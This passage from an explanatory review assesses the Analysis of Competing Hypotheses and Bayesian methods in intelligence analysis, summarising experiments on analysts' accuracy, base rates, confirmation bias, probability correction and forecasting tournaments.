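A better defence is that the tribe problem supplies numbers that analysts almost never have. Nobody has counted how often armies bring blood trucks to exercises. The CIA met this difficulty when it tried Bayes' rule around 1970. *Bayes' Theorem for Intelligence Analysis*, a 1972 article by Zlotnick, an analyst who took part, describes the procedure. For each new item of evidence, analysts judged only how many times more likely it was under one hypothesis than under the other, and a computer multiplied the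 current odds by that figure. Zlotnick thought that analysts who judged only items of evidence would have less reason to defend their earlier conclusions than in ordinary analysis. Critics replied that analysts would disagree about the figures and found it unnatural to give them. Supporters answered that analysts disagree anyway, and that hiding the disagreement does not help.

One of the harder problems the trial also exposed was that the weight of an item of evidence can depend on what came before it. Suppose that a big power threatens a small neighbour and then moves troops to the border. An analyst might think this move 90% likely before an invasion, 80% likely if the big power is only applying pressure, and 5% likely if it is doing neither. Early in the crisis, she thinks pressure without invasion is improbable, so the move may look seven times as likely if an invasion is coming as if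 it is not. After weeks of threats, she is sure that the alternative to invasion is pressure, so the same move is only slightly more likely if an invasion is coming. Pressure without invasion is the bluff that the Ostrel analyst left out at the start. ACH has an advantage here because analysts give each such possibility its own column in the first step, while the CIA's procedure compared only two hypotheses.

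Another difficulty was evidence that causes events instead of resulting from them. In 1962 President Kennedy warned the Soviet Union against putting strategic missiles in Cuba. He was more likely to say this if missiles were on the way, so an analyst who applied the rule mechanically would have raised the odds of missiles, even though Kennedy spoke to prevent them. Zlotnick dealt with this by asking the analyst to suppose the odds had been even before the warning and to estimate what they would be after it. He admitted that this let her opinion of the hypotheses influence the result again.

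Zlotnick found that evidence also became outdated, since governments change their minds, and that analysts judged a report's truth partly by whether they already believed its conclusion. He conceded that the arithmetic could correct errors in combining evidence but not errors in judging each item. He reported results "interesting enough" to justify more tests, but his article gives no overall figure showing whether the Bayesian analysts did better. He wrote that the CIA would need many current cases to find out, because most crises end with nothing happening.

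Bayesian analysis of disputed questions is still difficult. According to *Bayesian Comparison of Covid Origins Hypotheses* (2026), researchers have published several Bayesian analyses of where the Covid virus came from, with varying results. The paper attributes extreme likelihoods to simplified models that omit both variants of each hypothesis and doubts about the data. Suppose, for example, that a model implies some evidence is 1,000 times likelier under one hypothesis than another, but there is a 10% chance that the model is wrong and the evidence is equally likely under both. The evidence is then only about ten times likelier under the favoured hypothesis. An analyst who uses a precise formula with an overconfident model could do worse than one who marks the evidence with plus and minus signs.

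The last argument for the matrix is that it documents reasoning, which the National Academies also list among the aims of structured methods. The matrix could do this even if the totals mean nothing. But it would document reasoning better if the cells held likelihoods, because two analysts who both write a plus sign may mean likelihoods of 55% and 95% and never find out that they disagree.

### Proposed repairs

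Some researchers have kept the matrix but replaced its arithmetic. Valtorta and colleagues convert it into a Bayesian network, a diagram of linked events with probabilities that a computer updates when someone enters evidence. Their example asks whether terrorists will attack oil facilities around Abadan in Iran, with five hypotheses and seven items of evidence. Each hypothesis has an arrow to each item that bears on it, and each arrow carries likelihoods. One item is that a pipeline from Abadan crosses the border, which they treat as 70% likely if terrorists are going to bomb the pipeline and 1% likely if they are not. If the base rate of such an attack were 1%, this item would raise the probability to 41%.

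They point out that a matrix is a network with only two layers, so it cannot include links between items of evidence, links between hypotheses, or background conditions that affect several hypotheses. A fuller network can include all of these. Suppose that the Ostrel analyst's informant knows nothing about orders and invents them half the time when he sees blood trucks and 5% of the time when he doesn't. If his report arrives first, it raises the probability of an attack from 20% to 36%. When the satellite image then shows the trucks, the network gives 43%, the same as without his report, because the report adds no information once the analyst knows about the trucks.

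The tribe problem needs 48 likelihoods even without links among its twelve clues, and allowing for every possible link would take 4,095 probabilities for each tribe. In practice the analyst must decide which links to leave out. Valtorta and colleagues suggest starting figures to save work, but these are crude. In their example, every plus or minus in the matrix begins with a likelihood of one in seven if the hypothesis is true and one in ten if it is false. An item that the analyst marked as evidence against a hypothesis therefore counts as weak evidence for it until she corrects the figure. They call these figures only an initial assignment, and they had not tried the method in operational use. Other teams later tested network software on people.

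*Inference Networks and the Evaluation of Evidence* (2013) also warns that network programs hide their calculations "below the surface". For simple problems, it recommends writing out the likelihood ratios so the user can see how they combine. An analyst who has to explain a judgment to a minister may prefer a rough method she understands.

Pope and Jøsang use subjective logic, which lets an analyst say how much she doesn't know. Her opinion of a statement consists of belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to 1. To turn it into a probability, the program adds a share of the uncertainty, set by the base rate, to the belief:

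probability = belief + base rate × uncertainty

Belief of 0.7, disbelief of 0.1 and uncertainty of 0.2, with a base rate of 0.5, give a probability of 80%. The benefit of recording uncertainty separately is clearer when the probability is 50%. An analyst with strong evidence on both sides might have belief and disbelief of 0.5 each, while one with no evidence has an uncertainty of 1. With a base rate of 0.5, both would give a probability of 50%, but only the second should expect the next report to change her estimate much.

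In Pope and Jøsang's version, the program also calculates diagnosticity from the likelihoods. If an analyst estimates that blood trucks appear before 60% of attacks and at 20% of exercises, those figures already determine how diagnostic the trucks are, so a separate rating would add no information and could be inconsistent with them. For evidence like Kennedy's warning, the analyst instead judges how probable the hypothesis is with and without the evidence, which is close to Zlotnick's solution.

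Their advice on base rates is more doubtful. For events that happen only once, they recommend giving every hypothesis the same base rate and entering any reason to favour one as evidence, so that nobody counts it twice. But the equal base rate depends on how the analyst divides up the possibilities. With two hypotheses, attack and exercise, the Ostrel analyst would start at 50% for an attack. If she added bluffing as a third, she would start at 33%, though she has learned nothing about Ostrel. She would then have to adjust the starting figure for the two attacks in ten earlier build-ups, and the size of that adjustment is again her own judgment.

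Argumentation models can be built without likelihoods. Visser and colleagues interpret each plus sign in the matrix as a chain of steps towards the hypothesis, and each minus sign as an attack on the hypothesis or on one of the steps towards it. They also distinguish two kinds of rivalry between hypotheses that look the same in a matrix. "X committed the murder" directly contradicts "X did not commit the murder", while it conflicts with "Y committed the murder" only if there was a single murderer, which itself needs evidence. Unlike Heuer's scoring, *Value of Information for Argumentation based Intelligence Analysis* gives value to evidence that supports a hypothesis as well as to evidence that disproves it. The diagrams show where an argument is weak, but someone must still supply numbers to get a probability.

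In *Argument Mapping in Intelligence Analysis*, Johansson (2024) proposes using ACH and Bayesian analysis to find the main hypotheses, then mapping the arguments for them. *Analytic Abduction* (2026) adds a formal rule for when to commit to an explanation, a decision most of the other repairs leave to the analyst. It sets a threshold and a minimum separation between rival explanations. It also allows explanations to interact, as when an army is both holding an exercise and preparing to attack. Under such a rule, an analyst whose matrix scored one hypothesis at −1 and another at −2 might have to report that she had not yet reached a conclusion.

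## Experiments on the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses

Researchers can test whether ACH helps the people who use it by giving the same problem to two randomly assigned groups, only one of which uses ACH. If the groups' results differ by more than chance would explain, ACH is probably the cause.

Few researchers have tested the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH) in experiments. *Critical review of the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses technique* (2024) covers seven articles on six experiments and concludes that ACH has little or no overall benefit and may make judgment worse. David Mandel co-wrote the review and worked on three of the experiments, so the review isn't independent, but other researchers who tested ACH have also found little benefit.

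### The tribe experiment

The most detailed test on working analysts used the problem of the four tribes. Trainers at a British intelligence organisation asked 50 analysts who had signed up for a course to take part. The analysts were 28 years old on average and had 14 months' experience. Half, chosen at random, took a half-day class in ACH and then applied its eight steps to the problem with pen and paper. The other half, the control group, worked on the problem before taking the class, with two blank pages and any approach they liked.

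Two papers describe the results. Mandel and colleagues analysed the probabilities the analysts gave at the end, and Dhami and colleagues analysed their written working. Both papers concern the same 50 people on the same day, so neither is independent confirmation of the other.

| Result | ACH group | Control group |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mean absolute error | 0.26 | 0.21 |
| Sum of the probabilities for the four tribes | 1.77 | 1.54 |
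| Chose the most probable tribe | 9 of 25 | 8 of 24 |
| Ranked all four tribes correctly | 1 of 25 | 2 of 16 |
| Gave two or more tribes the same rank | 20 of 25 | 3 of 16 |
| Used the base rates | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
| Took account of diagnosticity | 20 of 25 | 8 of 25 |
| Correlation between rated and actual usefulness of clues | 0.68 | 0.17 |
| Tested how sensitive the conclusion was | 15 of 25 | 1 of 25 |
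| Reached a conclusion that matched their own working | 16 of 25 | 16 of 16 |

Some of the control group's totals are smaller because not everyone wrote down enough to score.

An analyst's absolute error is the average distance between her four probabilities and the correct ones. The average error was 26 percentage points in the ACH group and 21 in the control group, while random numbers would have given 33. Ignoring every clue and answering 25% for each tribe would have given an error of only 13.5 points.

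The analysts did worse than that largely because their probabilities were too high. The man could belong to only one tribe, so the four probabilities should have added up to 100%, but their sum averaged 177% with ACH and 154% without. When the same analysts judged only whether he came from a friendly or a hostile tribe, their two probabilities added up to about 100%. Psychologists call this the unpacking effect, in which people give a possibility more total probability when they judge its parts separately.

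The effect matters for any method that asks analysts to list more hypotheses. Suppose the Ostrel analyst gives 60% to an attack, 60% to an exercise and 57% to a bluff, which also adds up to 177%. If the minister sees only the first figure, he will think an attack is more likely than not. When the three figures are scaled down to add up to 100%, the probability of an attack is 34%.

The gap in accuracy between the groups could be due to chance. With 25 people in each, the results are compatible with anything from ACH reducing the error by 2 points to ACH increasing it by 11. The experiment therefore makes a large benefit unlikely on a problem of this kind, but it doesn't prove that ACH does harm. When Mandel and colleagues adjusted each analyst's figures to add up to 100%, the gap shrank to about one point.

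Heuer meant the matrix to rank hypotheses, not to measure their probabilities, so a defender of ACH could say that the error is the wrong test. Mandel and colleagues also compared each analyst's ranking of the tribes with the correct one. The average correlation was 0.29 with ACH and 0.24 without it. Both correlations are weak, and the difference between them is not significant. About a third of the analysts in each group chose the Conda, the most probable tribe, compared with the quarter expected from random guessing.

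The ACH group did much better at one task, judging how useful each clue was. Its ratings correlated at 0.68 with a measure of how much each clue improves the chance of picking the right tribe, compared with 0.17 for the group without ACH. This is the strongest evidence for the method from any of these experiments, and it also supports Heuer's advice to work along the rows.

But the ACH group's better judgment of the clues did not lead to better answers. Analysts in the control group who rated the clues well also tended to give more accurate probabilities, but there was almost no such link in the ACH group. Mandel and colleagues suggest that working along the rows helps analysts assess each item, but that ACH gives only a crude rule for combining the items into a judgment of each hypothesis. They call this explanation speculative and had not expected the result, so other researchers should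 repeat the test before anyone relies on it.

The disadvantage of ACH is clearer in the use of base rates, which here were the tribes' shares of the population. Only 3 of the 25 analysts using ACH took them into account, compared with 13 of the 25 who had no method. The problem stated these shares, but the ACH class did not teach analysts to use them. Even so, the group with no method found the right tribe no more often than the ACH group.

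### Whether the analysts followed the method

Only 5 of the 25 analysts who had just learned ACH ranked the tribes by the evidence against them alone, as ACH requires. Nineteen added up the evidence for and against each tribe, as most of the control group did. Dhami and colleagues think the analysts were right to do this, since it loses less information. They also report that army intelligence officers in a 2007 study by Stoney Trent and colleagues resisted using ACH despite training and repeated instructions. Even the British defence ministry's handbook departs from Heuer's rule, since it instructs analysts to score how likely the evidence is under each hypothesis and add up the scores.

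The experiment therefore tested ACH as analysts use it after a short class, not as Heuer designed it. The method probably would not have worked on this problem even if more people had followed it, because its scoring rule can leave all four tribes tied and ignores base rates.

The analysts also applied the rating scale unevenly, and only one person in the ACH group used it the same way for all twelve clues. An example from Mandel and colleagues shows how analysts who agree about the evidence can reach different conclusions because they use the scale differently. Three analysts agree that five items count mildly against hypothesis A and that three items count more strongly against hypothesis B. They all give A five ratings of −1, totaling −5, but they differ on how strong an item must be to earn −2. The first gives B three ratings of −2, totaling −6, and prefers A. The second gives B two ratings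 of −2 and one of −1, which produces a tie. The third gives B three ratings of −1 and prefers B.

This kind of inconsistency weakens the claim that ACH makes reasoning easier to check. Of the 25 analysts in the ACH group, 9 reached a conclusion that did not match their final matrix, so a reviewer who relied on the matrix would have misunderstood how they decided. In the control group, the researchers could compare working with conclusion for 16 people, and all 16 had reached the conclusion their working supported.

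Analysts may want to use a matrix even if they don't want to follow ACH's rule. In the control group, 16 of the 25 drew one without being told to, and 14 of these put the hypotheses across the top, as ACH does. A later experiment suggests that this is not the best layout. Researchers gave 161 students and staff at a British university a problem with two hypotheses and twelve items of evidence, each already marked as consistent or inconsistent with each hypothesis. They designed the problem so that people who counted only supporting evidence would choose one hypothesis, and people who counted opposing evidence, or both kinds, would choose the other.

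Most people who saw the hypotheses across the top, or read the same information as text, chose the answer reached by counting only supporting evidence. Most people who saw the hypotheses down the side chose the other answer. The researchers think having the hypotheses down the side is easier because people can read all the evidence on one hypothesis in a single line. The participants were mostly about twenty years old and had no training in analysis, and the researchers tested no more than two hypotheses, so agencies would need to run a trial with analysts before changing their forms.

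### Objections to the tribe experiment

Half a day is little time to learn an eight-step method that Heuer expected people to practise, and most of the analysts were new to the job. But this was the organisation's usual training. If ACH works only after months of practice, agencies gain little by teaching it in half a day.

The control group's instructions also overlapped with Heuer's advice. The researchers told it to consider how likely every hypothesis was, name the most diagnostic items and say why it had rejected the alternatives. People without any such instructions might have done worse, and the benefit of ACH might then have looked larger.

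Another limit is that the problem supplied all four hypotheses and all twelve clues, which are the answers to the early steps of ACH. An analyst trying to work out why a country has moved its troops would have to come up with the hypotheses and find the evidence. Everyone in the control group listed all four tribes, so ACH could not improve on that. It may have helped a little with the evidence, since 23 people in the ACH group used all twelve clues, compared with 17 in the control group.

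Mandel et al. and Dhami et al. expected the objection that real problems are messier than their experimental tasks. They reply that a method that does not help with clear, reliable information is unlikely to help with doubtful information. This is only partly convincing, because a matrix may be worth the trouble only when there is too much evidence to remember. The American primer praises ACH for such cases.

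The benchmark assumes that the clues are independent, but the Conda remain the most probable tribe after allowing for the link between the two languages. The probabilities that sum to more than 100% are wrong under any assumption, and the finding about the base rates doesn't depend on the benchmark.

### Doubtful evidence and related clues

Analysts rarely receive exact percentages, so Karvetski and Mandel (2020), in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, tested ACH on the kind of evidence analysts usually see. They recruited 227 Canadians with university degrees through an online panel and asked them to imagine working for a police agency. In each of six cases, participants judged whether a graffiti suspect was a gang member or a street artist. They were given a background check, which described one of these possibilities as "likely" or "highly likely", and claims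 from two informants graded by the Admiralty code.

The researchers randomly assigned some participants to use ACH. These participants saw a one-page introduction, rated the credibility and relevance of each item of evidence, filled in a matrix, and added up the negative scores using the formula from a widely used ACH program. The others only read the case and gave their probability estimates.

Because the suspects were invented, no one could check whether they were really in a gang. The researchers therefore measured whether each participant's judgments were consistent with one another, rather than whether they were accurate. Before judging the cases, each participant said what she took the terms used to rate informants and their information to mean. On average, participants thought that a "completely reliable" informant with "completely credible" information would be right 83% of the time,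 and that an informant whose reliability could not be judged, with "possibly true" information, would be right 44% of the time. The researchers then applied Bayes' rule to each participant's own figures and compared the result with her answers.

In one of their examples, a participant thinks that "likely" means 75%, that the best informants are right 95% of the time and that doubtful ones are right 55% of the time. According to the background check, the suspect is likely to be a street artist, so she starts with odds of 3 to 1 that he is one. A doubtful informant agrees, so she multiplies the odds by 55/45. One of the best informants says that he is a gang member, so she divides them by 95/5, or 19. The odds that he is a street artist fall to about 0.19 to 1, a probability of about 16%.

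People in both groups adjusted their beliefs much less than their own figures implied. After the researchers scaled each pair of answers to add up to 100%, the average answer was 13 points away from 50%, whereas applying Bayes' rule to participants' figures gave an average of 33 points. ACH made no difference to this gap, or to how often participants favoured the hypothesis that was more probable by their own figures, which they did in about 65% of cases.

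The cases came in pairs that were identical except that the researchers had swapped "gang member" and "street artist". A consistent person would swap her probabilities too. The ACH group's answers to each pair were inconsistent by 22 points on average, and the control group's by 18. This 4-point difference is small and just short of the usual threshold for significance, but it is in the wrong direction for a method meant to make reasoning more consistent.

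Karvetski and Mandel also looked at how ACH users rated worthless evidence. If a participant believes that an informant is right half the time, the informant's claim should not favour either hypothesis. ACH users still tended to rate such a claim as more consistent with the hypothesis it named. On average, worthless claims affected the scores about a third as much as claims from an informant the participants considered certain to be right. A matrix is supposed to expose evidence that doesn't distinguish between hypotheses, but it can't if the person filling it in counts a claim that someone is a gang member as evidence for that hypothesis even when they believe the informant is right only half the time.

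This experiment addresses the objection about exact percentages, and it avoids the doubt about linked clues because the researchers told participants that the items were independent. But the participants were not analysts, and an analyst with years of practice at grading informants might rate them more carefully. The case also had only two hypotheses and three items of evidence, so it hardly needed a matrix.

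Real clues are often linked. *Improving Probability Judgment in Intelligence Analysis* (Karvetski, Mandel and Irwin, 2020) compared ACH with a method based on Bayes' rule. By Karvetski and Mandel's account of that study, people using ACH tended to rate two perfectly linked clues as separate evidence, more so when the researchers made the link easier to see. Those who judged the probabilities before and after using ACH gave less coherent answers afterwards, and the ACH group's accuracy did not differ significantly from the control group's. The participants were again stand-ins for analysts, but the result supports the criticism that ACH counts related evidence more than once.

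### Small early studies

The earliest and most favourable experiment was by Robert Folker, a US Air Force sergeant, who tested ACH on analysts at military intelligence centres and published the results in January 2000. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Rethinking Intelligence Analysis* (2006), he found that ACH had significant advantages over less formal approaches and concluded that analysis would benefit from more structure. *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses* (Cheikes, Brown and colleagues, 2004) describes the same results as mixed, because ACH helped analysts find the right answer to one of his two problems but not the other. Both problems had fewer than 20 items of evidence. One success in two problems is encouraging, but the benefit could easily depend on the problem.

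Cheikes and colleagues then ran their own test at MITRE, a non-profit research company that works for the US government. A journal published the same study in 2008 with Paul Lehner as first author. The researchers asked 24 people, 12 of whom had worked as intelligence analysts, what had caused an explosion in a gun turret of the battleship USS *Iowa* in 1989. The three hypotheses were that a crewman had rammed the powder bags in too hard, that friction had caused a spark, and that the gun captain had hidden a device to kill himself and others.

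Participants read 60 items of evidence in four rounds. The researchers chose the items so that the first two rounds favoured the ramming and the hidden device, and the last two counted against them. After each round, participants divided 100 points among the hypotheses. By the researchers' ratings, friction should have been ahead at the end, but it was not ahead in either group. The points for friction rose from 23 to 32 with ACH and fell from 30 to 29 without it, but individuals varied so much that the difference could be due to chance. Nobody has settled what caused the explosion, so participants who disagreed with the researchers were not necessarily wrong.

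The researchers measured confirmation bias separately, by correlating how strongly participants believed a hypothesis after one round with how much support they found for it in the next. The correlation would be about zero if earlier opinions had no influence. Among people who had never been analysts, it was much lower with ACH (0.19) than without it (0.77). Former and current analysts showed little bias even without ACH. Their correlation was 0.18 without it and 0.30 with it, a difference that could be due to chance.

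The improvement among novices is the best experimental evidence that ACH reduces confirmation bias, but it comes from seven people who used the method and five who did not. The researchers also treated each person's nine pairs of ratings as separate observations, which makes the result look stronger than a sample of twelve can support. The ACH group rated the evidence while reading it, whereas the others filled in the same matrix only after reaching their final verdict, and people who have already made up their minds may rate evidence to fit their conclusion. The researchers found no sign of this among the experienced analysts but could not check for it among the novices.

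The pattern fits Karvetski and Mandel's suggestion that ACH may help weak reasoners and hinder strong ones, because it shifts attention from the subject to the steps of the method. Nobody seems to have tested this directly. If it is right, agencies should stop requiring ACH from their best analysts but might still teach it to beginners, although the beginners in the tribe experiment did not benefit.

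Dhami and colleagues summarise two other small studies. In 2008 Gregorio Convertino and colleagues gave a shared version of ACH to nine groups of three students working in different places. Every group showed confirmation bias, and it was stronger in groups whose members started with similar beliefs. One objection to the other experiments is that they tested individuals, when Heuer thought ACH was especially useful for discussing disagreements. This study tested groups, but they all used ACH, so it can't show whether the method helped. It does support Heuer's advice to bring together people with different views.

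In 2012 Donald Kretz and colleagues ran an experiment with 27 junior engineers that compared ACH with two other techniques, one of which was drawing links between people and events. The ACH users did not consistently think of more hypotheses or choose better-supported ones. Neither of the other techniques is mainly for testing hypotheses, so ACH should have had an advantage. Some people in the comparison groups already knew ACH, though, and may have used it.

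Mandel and his co-authors think these studies justify caution about ACH. Stephen Coulthart's 2017 review, by contrast, called ACH effective, with a "highly credible evidence base". They reject his conclusion because the early studies had small samples and poor or missing comparison groups, and almost none measured accuracy. For the same reasons, those studies can't be used as proof that ACH fails.

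### Criminal cases

Some researchers have proposed ACH for investigators and judges, who also choose between explanations of incomplete evidence. Maegherman, Ask and colleagues (2020), in *Test of the analysis of competing hypotheses in legal decision-making*, gave 191 law students a criminal case with a main suspect. Some students learned about ACH and the others read general information about biases. Each could then ask 6 questions from a list of 24, half of which would reveal evidence against the suspect and half evidence in his favour.

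Students in both groups preferred questions that might clear the suspect, and rated the answers that favoured him as more important. The expected bias, asking mostly about guilt, did not appear, so ACH could not correct it. The students also failed to apply ACH properly, and only about a third of those who had learned it said that they had used the matrix.

Law students may be more alert to the possibility of innocence than a detective who has spent a month pursuing one suspect, because their courses teach them to presume it. *Facilitating falsification in legal decision-making*, a thesis from Maastricht University, combined experiments on students with a survey, interviews and a case study of judges. Its findings suggest that judges understand the need to look for evidence against a theory but struggle to do it in practice.

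### How biased analysts are

A method for reducing confirmation bias can't help analysts much if they seldom show it. Martin Tolcott and colleagues found strong signs of the bias in 1989, in an experiment that Cheikes and colleagues describe. Pairs of US Army intelligence analysts predicted which of three routes an enemy would use to attack, then received three rounds of 15 reports. In each round, three reports supported each of the two most likely routes and nine were neutral, so the evidence as a whole gave the analysts no reason to become surer of either.

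The analysts' confidence was high and tended to rise anyway. They usually recognised when a report contradicted their hypothesis, but gave it less weight than supporting reports, and sometimes treated it as neutral or as enemy deception. Cheikes and colleagues also found that people almost never read evidence against a hypothesis as evidence for it, but gave more weight to evidence for the hypothesis they preferred. This bias is harder to spot in a finished report than misread evidence, because every statement about which way the evidence points may be correct.

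Giving less weight to a contradicting report can be sensible if its source is doubtful. A report that conflicts with many reliable ones is also more likely to be false. But this can't explain why the Army analysts became more confident when the reports were balanced, unless they had better reasons for their first choice than the researchers allowed for.

More recent experiments reflect better on analysts. In the control group of the tribe experiment, the researchers could identify the method of 20 people, and only 4 of them relied on supporting evidence alone. In the study that tested the layout of the matrix, 62 Dutch military analysts and officer cadets also worked on four problems. Their answers to two of these, taken together, suggested that 66% weighed the evidence for and against, 19% counted only the evidence in favour, and 15% counted only the evidence against, as ACH requires.

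The other two problems differed in how credible the evidence was, so someone who paid attention to credibility would change her answer. Nearly all of those who weighed both sides changed their answers, as did 73% of those who counted only supporting evidence. Only a third of those who counted only the evidence against did, though there were just nine of them. This last group reasoned most like the ACH rule and took the least notice of credibility.

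The Dutch analysts' task could not have revealed the bias that Tolcott's analysts showed. The researchers had already marked each item as consistent or inconsistent and stated its credibility, so the analysts did not have to decide how much to believe an unwelcome report. The researchers also inferred each person's method from only two choices. The results are good evidence that most analysts don't simply ignore evidence against a hypothesis when someone has labelled it for them, but they provide little evidence about how analysts treat a report that contradicts a judgment they have defended for years.

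In an experiment published in 2019, Whitesmith studied how people revise their beliefs as information arrives, testing the version of ACH that the British Cabinet Office taught to intelligence staff. Karvetski and Mandel report that it did not reduce confirmation bias or serial position effects, in which people give an item more or less weight because of its place in the sequence. The possibility that someone was lying had the largest effect on how credible people found the information.

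*Predicting Serial Position Effects*, a chapter of Whitesmith's book on the subject, combines earlier studies and finds no compelling evidence that either bias affects intelligence analysis differently from other work. How much the order of information matters probably depends on how much information there is, whether people have to rely on memory, and whether they must account for their judgment. An analyst who reads thirty reports over a month and recalls them under a deadline may therefore be more affected by order than a volunteer with three items on a screen.

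In a note on the annotation site Hypothesis, a reader of the 2024 review suggests that Heuer's work may already have reduced the bias among analysts, which would also explain the weak results. The dates fit, since Tolcott's study came ten years before Heuer's book and the Dutch one came long after it. But the two studies used such different tasks that the dates alone can't show a change. To find out, researchers would have to give Tolcott's battlefield problem to analysts today, including some who have never heard of ACH, who may now be hard to find in an intelligence agency.

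## Experiments on other ways to improve analysts' judgment

The analysts in the tribe experiment did badly with or without ACH, and much of their error came from probabilities that added up to far more than 100%. An agency can correct this afterwards with arithmetic, without changing how the analysts work.

### Correcting and averaging

Mandel and colleagues replaced each analyst's four probabilities with the nearest set that adds up to 100%. If an analyst gives the tribes 20%, 30%, 40% and 30%, which total 120%, the correction subtracts 5 percentage points from each, leaving 15%, 25%, 35% and 25%. This cut the mean absolute error for all 50 analysts from 0.23 to 0.15. Averaging the corrected probabilities across the analysts cut it to 0.09, 61% below the original error.

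Dividing each figure by the analyst's total is simpler and would have done slightly better, with an error of 0.13 before any averaging. The choice of rule matters most for unlikely hypotheses. If the Ostrel analyst gives 70% to an exercise, 60% to an attack and 5% to a bluff, the nearest set that adds up to 100% is 55%, 45% and 0%, which rules out the bluff. Dividing by her total of 135% gives 52%, 44% and 4%. Agencies that worry about deception should prefer to divide, since a well-hidden deception may look unlikely.

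Neither improvement shows that the analysts knew much. After the first correction, a typical analyst was still no better than someone who ignored every clue and answered 25% for each tribe. The researchers also shuffled each analyst's own figures among the tribes. The error was 0.16 for the shuffled figures and 0.13 for the real ones, so the analysts' figures gave little information about which tribe was more likely.

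Averaging random answers reduced error about as much as averaging the analysts' answers did. The average of many random answers is close to 25% for each tribe, which is a reasonable answer when the correct figures run from 8% to 46%. But averaging over larger groups improved the ranking of the tribes only when the answers came from analysts, so the analysts had some knowledge of the order that their individual errors had hidden.

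Groups of three achieved most of the reduction in error, and adding a fourth person brought no significant gain. Giving more weight to analysts whose figures were more coherent didn't help either, though it had helped in an earlier study that used general-knowledge questions. Mandel and colleagues suggest that the more coherent people in that study may have been the ones who knew the facts, whereas everyone in the tribe experiment had the same information.

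An agency could easily ask three analysts for separate figures, but this would help less if all three relied on the same bad source, as the analysts who believed Curveball did.

Agencies can also correct for analysts' habitual caution. Mandel and colleagues cite a 2014 study of real strategic forecasts, which found that intelligence analysts were underconfident because their probabilities were too close to 50%. Moving the figures towards 0% or 100% removed much of this bias. An agency can do this only if it has recorded its forecasts as numbers and checked them against what happened.

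### Teaching Bayes' rule by counting

Training might make an analyst consider a base rate she has ignored, which correction can't do because it only makes her figures add up. The most promising kind teaches people to count imagined cases, as the Ostrel analyst could with 100 build-ups on the border. Psychologists call such counts natural frequencies.

The standard example is breast cancer screening. Suppose 1% of the women screened have cancer, and the test is positive for 80% of those who have it and 9.6% of those who don't. Of 1,000 women, 103 test positive, and 8 of those (just under 8%) have cancer. When a researcher gave 100 physicians the percentages, 95 of them estimated the chance that a woman who tests positive has cancer at about ten times the correct figure.

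*Instruction in information structuring improves Bayesian judgment in intelligence analysts* (Mandel, 2015) reports an experiment with 43 trainees at Canada's school of military intelligence. They worked on eight problems, followed a short tutorial that taught the method with tree diagrams, and then worked on eight more problems of the same difficulty. In each problem they had to judge whether a stranger belonged to group A or group B. For example, the stranger might have a characteristic shared by 42% of group A and 2% of group B. The groups are the same size, so the probability that the stranger belongs to group A is 42/44, or 95%. People often answer 42% for A and 2% for B, confusing the share of each group that has the characteristic with the probability that the stranger belongs to that group.

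The share of trainees who gave pairs of probabilities that added up to 100% on every problem rose from 54% before the tutorial to 83% after it. (These figures leave out three people who mostly answered 50%.) The share who always chose the group they had rated more probable rose from 53% to 83%, although the tutorial had not mentioned choices.

There was no control group, so some of the gain may have come from practice. The trainees may also have simply remembered from the tutorial, a few minutes earlier, that the two probabilities should add up to 100%. Because the two groups were always the same size, the test could not show whether the trainees had learned to use base rates, which most ACH users in the tribe experiment ignored.

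There is better evidence that the skill lasts, but it doesn't come from analysts. Mandel cites three experiments by Peter Sedlmeier and Gerd Gigerenzer, in which people had one or two hours of teaching. Those who learned to draw frequency diagrams did as well five weeks or three months later as right after the lesson, while those who learned the formula had forgotten much of it.

Hoffrage, Krauss and colleagues (2015) found in *Natural frequencies improve Bayesian reasoning in simple and complex inference tasks* that counts also help when there are several clues or more than two hypotheses. But drawing the counts as a tree soon becomes impractical. A full tree for the tribe problem, with four tribes and twelve yes-or-no clues, would have 16,384 final branches.

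### Forecasting tournaments

In 2011 the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, started a tournament in which university teams competed to forecast world events. Volunteers gave probabilities for questions such as whether a leader would lose office by a certain date. Once the answer was known, the organisers scored each forecast using the Brier score, which in its simplest form is the squared difference between the forecast and the result. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't.

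The winning team was the Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers. It randomly assigned some volunteers to a training course of less than an hour, which taught them to start from base rates and to average several estimates. Over four years, the trained volunteers' scores were 6% to 11% better than untrained volunteers'. Volunteers who worked in online teams also did better than those who worked alone. The project put the most accurate 2% into teams of their own, and these "superforecasters" did better still, though they were already better forecasters. According to Mandel and colleagues, superforecasters' answers to unrelated probability problems are also more coherent than other forecasters' answers.

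The forecasts were about real events with uncertain evidence, so this is better evidence of what might help analysts on the job than the tribe problem is. But the forecasters were volunteers, and the organisers had already turned each problem into a question with a clear answer and a deadline, whereas the Ostrel analyst would first have to decide whether shelling across the border counts as an attack.

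American analysts have had their own prediction market on a classified network, where they could see the combined estimate as they made their forecasts. Stastny and Lehner reported in 2018 that the market was substantially more accurate than the agencies' ordinary reports on the same questions. The reports seldom gave numbers, so five analysts read them and estimated the probabilities the wording implied. Mandel reanalysed the data in 2019 and found that the five readers' own forecasts were as accurate as the market. Some of the reports' apparent inaccuracy may therefore have come from translating their words into numbers.

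In *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft*, published by the research institute RAND in May, Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro (2026) propose that agencies combine forecasting with the structured techniques they already use, such as scenario planning and red-team analysis. For example, a red team might write the case that Ostrel will attack, then give a probability that its troops will cross the border by 30 June. This is only a proposal, but agencies could test it by having some red teams give such probabilities and others write only the case, then comparing the accuracy of the final estimates.

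### CREATE and BARD

IARPA also paid for research on structured techniques. Its CREATE programme (Crowdsourcing Evidence, Argumentation, Thinking and Evaluation) funded four university teams to build software that groups could use to reason together. Monash University in Australia led the work on BARD, in which small groups build a Bayesian network. Route Fifty's *Leveraging the wisdom (and ignorance) of crowds* (2017) describes the plans of the other three. The University of Melbourne's SWARM would combine people's contributions using statistics on their strengths and biases. Syracuse University's TRACE would divide work better among a crowd. George Mason University's Co-Arg would add crowds to Cogent, its program for diagramming evidence.

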